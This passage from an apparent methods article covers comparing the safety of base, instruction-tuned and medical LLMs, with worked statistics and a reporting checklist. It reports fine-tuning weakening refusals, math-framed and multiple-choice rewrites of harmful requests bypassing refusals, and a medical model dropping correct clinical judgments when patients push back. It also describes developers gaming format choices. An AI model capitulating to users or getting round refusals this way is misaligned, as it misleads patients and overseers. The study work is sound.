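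Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, measured a different propensity, that of abandoning a correct clinical judgment when the patient contradicts the evidence. Qwen3-8B did so in 27.3% of the cases it had first judged correctly, and a medically tuned version did so in 50.0%. These rates are based on only 33 and 28 cases. If the cases are treated as independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The study also found that a heavily compressed model rarely changed its judgments, apparently because it processed too little of the case to react to the contradiction. Its stability was a sign of damage, as is a low harmful rate from a model that answers in single letters.

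### A real loss or an effect of the test

The strongest evidence that tuning weakens refusal comes from tests that use the same prompt before and after tuning. In the GSM8K experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the rate of harmful responses rose from 2.75% to 11.00% with the plain chat template at every stage. It also rose with each of the other four templates when the researchers used the same one for tuning and testing. Incoherent output probably doesn't explain the increase, because GPT-4 is unlikely to give a stray letter or number its highest rating for harm.

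The effect of adding safety examples to the mathematics data supports the same conclusion. When the researchers mixed in 2,483 harmful requests with safe responses, the harmful rate with plain chat fell from 11.00% to 0.25%. They then tried 100 requests that begin like a school mathematics problem and end by asking for something harmful. The original model gave the most harmful kind of reply to 4% of these, the model tuned on mathematics to 22%, and the one with added safety examples to 14%. The added examples restored refusal for direct requests, which resembled them, but much less for requests that resembled the mathematics problems. A judge that misread the tuned model's style would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

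But the same model, tuned with plain chat, gave the most harmful kind of reply to only 1.08% of direct requests when tested with a safety prompt. It could still refuse, but tuning had changed when it did. Whether this counts as a loss of safety depends on whether the claim is about the model with the safety prompt or without it. A company whose product always includes the prompt would see little change, while people who use the model without it would face a higher risk.

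The evidence for a measurement error is much stronger for the Qwen models tuned on ARC, because the researchers could see that replies marked as harmful contained no harmful help. A corrected analysis would start by counting incoherent replies separately. For II-Medical, nobody yet knows how much of the loss comes from the model and how much from the test. The drop in later turns makes a real weakness likely, but the difference of 1.10 to 1.55 points is a poor estimate of its size until someone tests both models with documented templates and reads the replies.

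## Adjusting and reporting a safety comparison

A hypothetical comparison shows how an evaluator can handle these problems. The evaluator tests a base model, the developer's instruction-tuned version of it, and a medical model that another team fine-tuned from the instruction-tuned version. Each model receives the same 400 harmful requests twice, once as zero-shot chat and once as a completion prompt that includes a few harmless questions with helpful answers. A language model judge sorts each output into one of four categories, and people check a sample of its decisions for each model.

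| | Refusal | Safe answer | Harmful answer | Incoherent | Harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat: base | 40 | 60 | 100 | 200 | 25 |
| Chat: medical | 180 | 80 | 120 | 20 | 30 |
| Chat: instruction-tuned | 300 | 60 | 36 | 4 | 9 |
| Completion: base | 60 | 110 | 210 | 20 | 52.5 |
| Completion: medical | 140 | 90 | 160 | 10 | 40 |
| Completion: instruction-tuned | 240 | 80 | 72 | 8 | 18 |

The base model looks safer than the medical model in chat format, where 25% of the base model's outputs are harmful, compared with 30% of the medical model's. In completion format, the base model looks less safe, with 52.5% of its outputs harmful compared with 40% for the medical model. The gap between the medical and instruction-tuned models hardly changes, from 21 percentage points in chat to 22 in completion.

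### Four kinds of output

A safe answer responds to the request without giving dangerous help, for instance by explaining why a mixture of drugs is deadly. An incoherent output might be a stray letter, a loop of repeated words or text unrelated to the request. Many scorers have only two categories, and they differ in how they classify safe answers and incoherent outputs. The base model's failure rate in chat would be 90% if the scorer counted everything except a refusal as a failure, 75% if a judge mistook incoherent text for harm, and 25% if the judge correctly looked for harmful content.

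Real scorers can disagree by as much. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, collected one response from each of 13 open models to every request in five safety benchmarks, then scored all the responses with each benchmark's scorer. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer marked 97% of the responses to its own benchmark's requests as unsafe, because it treated almost any answer as a failure. The other four scorers marked between 12% and 45% of the same responses as unsafe.

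Changing the scorer generally moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the set of requests did, though the researchers call this result suggestive because they had so few models. Models tuned for a particular field had the least stable rankings. One finance model moved across nine of the 13 places depending on the requests and scorer, and Meditron3, a medical model, moved across six. The study did not vary the prompt format, and doing so could add instability.

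Before trusting a gap between two models, the evaluator can calculate how many of the judge's labels would have to be wrong to erase it. In chat, the medical model has 84 more answers labeled harmful than the instruction-tuned model. If the judge made no mistakes on the instruction-tuned model, 84 of the medical model's 120 "harmful" labels would have to be false for the two models to be equally harmful. Someone who read 50 of those 120 answers would almost certainly notice that many errors. But 20 false labels would be enough to erase the base model's apparent advantage over the medical model.

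### Bounds for incoherent outputs

Half of the base model's chat outputs (200 of 400) are incoherent, and how to count them depends on the claim. An incoherent reply gives a user no dangerous help, so 25% is the right figure for how often this model gives harmful answers in this chat format. That figure is a poor estimate of how often the model would help with harmful requests if it could handle the format, because the incoherent outputs provide no evidence about that. For that claim, the evaluator can calculate a lowest and a highest harmful rate, as with answers that an extractor misses.

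The base model's harmful response rate in the chat format is 25% if none of its incoherent outputs are counted as harmful, and 75% if all of them are. The true rate lies between these two figures, whatever the model would have written in place of the incoherent text. The smallest possible gap between two models is the lowest rate of the first minus the highest rate of the second, and the largest possible gap is the highest rate of the first minus the lowest rate of the second.

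| Gap in harmful rate (points) | Chat | Range in chat | Completion | Range in completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical minus instruction-tuned | 21 | 20 to 26 | 22 | 20 to 24.5 |
| Base minus instruction-tuned | 16 | 15 to 66 | 34.5 | 32.5 to 39.5 |
| Base minus medical | −5 | −10 to 45 | 12.5 | 10 to 17.5 |

In chat, the base model could be anywhere from 10 points safer than the medical model to 45 points less safe. In each of the other two comparisons, the same model is safer across the whole range.

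An evaluator can narrow a range like this by making assumptions, but improving the format is safer. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, has a checklist that includes detecting and fixing egregious failures before researchers draw conclusions about a model. The evaluator might find that the chat template lacks a line break, or that the base model needs a few earlier exchanges in the prompt to recognise a conversation.

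### Why dropping incoherent outputs can mislead

Dropping the incoherent outputs and calculating the harmful rate among the rest makes the base model look less safe in both formats, so the disagreement between the formats seems to disappear. In chat, the rate is 50% for the base model (100/200) and 31.6% for the medical model (120/380). In completion, the rates are 55.3% and 41.0%.

However, the two models' remaining outputs answer different requests. Suppose 200 of the requests ask for dangerous instructions and 200 ask for abusive messages, and the chat results break down like this:

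| Harmful answers / coherent outputs | Instructions | Abusive messages | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 99/165 (60%) | 1/35 (3%) | 100/200 (50%) |
| Medical model | 114/190 (60%) | 6/190 (3%) | 120/380 (31.6%) |

When the two models write coherently, they comply with requests for harmful instructions at the same rate, and with requests for abuse at the same low rate. The base model's overall rate of harmful output is higher only because most of its coherent outputs are instructions, perhaps because pretraining contained so many of them. The difference is a selection effect, since requests that a model answers incoherently are left out of its rate.

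The evaluator could instead compare the models only on requests that both answered coherently. Both models would then be scored on the same requests, but these make up at most half of the test and weren't chosen to be representative. The rate among coherent outputs is worth reporting as an extra figure, along with the number of outputs left out.

### Intervals for paired requests

Because the models received the same requests, the evaluator should compare them request by request. Suppose that in chat, 26 requests drew harmful answers from both the medical and the instruction-tuned model, 94 from the medical model only, and 10 from the instruction-tuned model only. The requests on which the models agree cancel out:

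Gap = (94 − 10) / 400 = 21 points

Standard error = √(94 + 10 − (94 − 10)² / 400) / 400 = 2.3 points

The paired 95% interval runs from 16.4 to 25.6 points. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated samples would give 15.7 to 26.3. Readers can't calculate the paired interval from the totals for each model, so the evaluator has to publish the paired counts or the label for every request.

| | Harmful from the first model only | Harmful from the second model only | Gap (points) | 95% interval |
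|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical and instruction-tuned, chat | 94 | 10 | 21 | 16.4 to 25.6 |
| Medical and instruction-tuned, completion | 106 | 18 | 22 | 17.0 to 27.0 |
| Base and medical, chat | 50 | 70 | −5 | −10.3 to 0.3 |
| Base and medical, completion | 100 | 50 | 12.5 | 6.6 to 18.4 |

These intervals account for chance in the choice of requests but not for the uncertainty from incoherent outputs. To include both, the evaluator can recalculate them, counting incoherent outputs in the way that most weakens the conclusion. Here, that means counting all of the instruction-tuned model's incoherent outputs as harmful and none of the medical model's. The gap is then 20 points in both formats and the interval starts at about 15, so the medical model still gives harmful answers clearly more often.

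A model's replies also vary from run to run, and the settings that control this differ between benchmarks. Fraser and colleagues list papers that used temperatures from 0.01 to 1.0. An evaluator who collects several replies per request should resample whole requests, keeping all the replies from every model and format together. The same resampling gives an interval for the format-by-model interaction. That interaction is 17.5 points for the base and medical models and 1 point for the medical and instruction-tuned models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative, a regression that estimates each item's difficulty and separates the sources of variation.

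None of this shows what medical tuning does in general, because the comparison includes only one medical model, and retraining it with another random seed could change its score by several points.

### Which formats count

If a hospital will use one of these models in a chat product, the evaluator should name that product's format, including its system prompt, and base the conclusion only on results in that format. The hospital also needs to see the base model's 200 incoherent replies beside its harmful rate.

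A claim about how the models tend to behave more generally requires testing them in several formats. A format is defensible if people use it or if it is native to at least one of the models. The evaluator should choose the formats before seeing any safety results and try them on harmless requests first. If the base model answers half of the harmless chat requests with nonsense, the evaluator has a good reason to exclude chat for that model. An evaluator who made that decision after seeing the harmful rates could exclude chat to get the result they preferred.

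A format that every model can handle may still change the behavior under test. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which rewriting harmful requests as multiple-choice questions systematically bypassed refusals. The harmless worked examples in the invented completion format could have a similar effect, so the base model's 52.5% can't be taken as its "true" rate either.

Once the formats are fixed, the evaluator can choose to report that one model gives more harmful answers than another only if the gap has the same direction in every defensible format. The direction must also hold when counting incoherent outputs in the least favorable way and after accounting for the paired interval.

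| Pair | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Medical and instruction-tuned | The medical model gives more harmful answers, by about 21 or 22 points in the formats tested |
| Base and instruction-tuned | The base model gives more harmful answers, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the format |
| Base and medical | Not comparable across these formats |

This rule is cautious, but a developer could exploit it to hide a poor result. Each added format is another chance for the models' ranking to change, so the developer could include a format that barely works. This is another reason to fix the list of formats in advance. The rule also can't detect whether the ranking would change under a format that nobody tested.

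"Not comparable" is the right conclusion when the models' safety ranking reverses between defensible formats, when incoherent outputs could change the ranking, or when no format gets coherent answers from both models. It is also right when the judge makes enough mistakes on one model to account for the gap. It does not mean that the models are equally safe. Supporting that claim would require narrow ranges for the gap, close to zero, in every format.

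The evaluator can still report narrower findings. In completion format with harmless examples, the base model's rate of harmful answers was 12.5 percentage points higher than the medical model's. In chat format, half of the base model's outputs were incoherent. These findings are more useful than an average of the two formats, which would put the base model's rate 3.75 points below the medical model's and wouldn't describe the result in either format.

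### A short reporting list

A report on a safety comparison should include:

1. the claim, and the deployed format if the claim is about a product;
2. the exact version of each model, its parent and its known training stages;
3. the complete input in each format, with the chat template, system prompt and worked examples, plus the temperature, length limit and reasoning setting;
4. any formats the evaluator tried and dropped, with the reasons;
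5. the counts of refusals, safe answers, harmful answers and incoherent outputs for every model and format;
6. the judge's version, instructions and scoring threshold, and its agreement with human readers for each model separately;
7. the gap between each pair of models in each format, with its range and paired interval;
8. the conclusion for each pair, including "not comparable".

### How published guidance compares

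NAAIMES, a network of ten governments and government bodies including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, develops methods for testing AI. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly recommends scoring every model's outputs in the same way but standardising prompts only as far as the test's purpose requires. It also recommends recording the model version, provider, prompt templates and settings, and checking automated judges against human judgments. It warns that a wrongly configured chat template can degrade a model's performance in ways that are hard to see in total scores, and suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores.

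But the guidance excludes refusal tests, propensity tests and the interpretation of results, which are the main parts of this comparison. It suggests that evaluators may adjust prompts to reduce refusals when measuring the upper limit of a capability, but doing so in a refusal test would change the behavior being measured. Its advice to develop prompts on separate data still applies, so the evaluator should not use any of the 400 test requests to choose the formats. The guidance also advises evaluators to look for formatting errors and sort failures into categories, but it gives no rule for counting such failures in a score.

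UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises the network's earlier discussions. Members agreed that evaluators should test either a model's best performance or its expected performance in use, depending on their objective, and that reports should describe each evaluation separately, including how the evaluators prompted the model. They did not agree on how flexible report templates should be. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened a draft guide for public comment. The guide covers analysis and reporting for automated benchmarks.

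Reporting templates for developers and benchmark designers ask for many of the same details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for developers' published reports on chemical and biological risks, asks them to state for each test how their prompting differed from their usual approach, how they graded the answers and how uncertain the result is. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks how sensitive the results are to prompting and lists paired comparisons as one way to express uncertainty. The checklist in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calls for the variance of scores across random seeds, rephrased prompts and versions of the evaluator. Reporting each model's variance separately is not enough for a comparison, though, because it doesn't show whether the gap between two models changes with the format.

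Khan and Hadfield-Menell ask for the fullest description of scoring, including the judge's instructions, the threshold, the alternatives considered and whether the result holds with a different scorer. They note that developers cite safety benchmarks in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and that laws such as the EU's AI Act require evaluations of some models. They argue that when such rules don't specify what counts as valid evidence, developers have considerable freedom to choose the requests, scorers and thresholds behind a safety claim. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a proposal from Canada's AI safety institute to be as open as possible about methods while withholding dangerous details. An evaluator could follow it by publishing the templates, the harmless examples and all the counts, but not the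 harmful answers.
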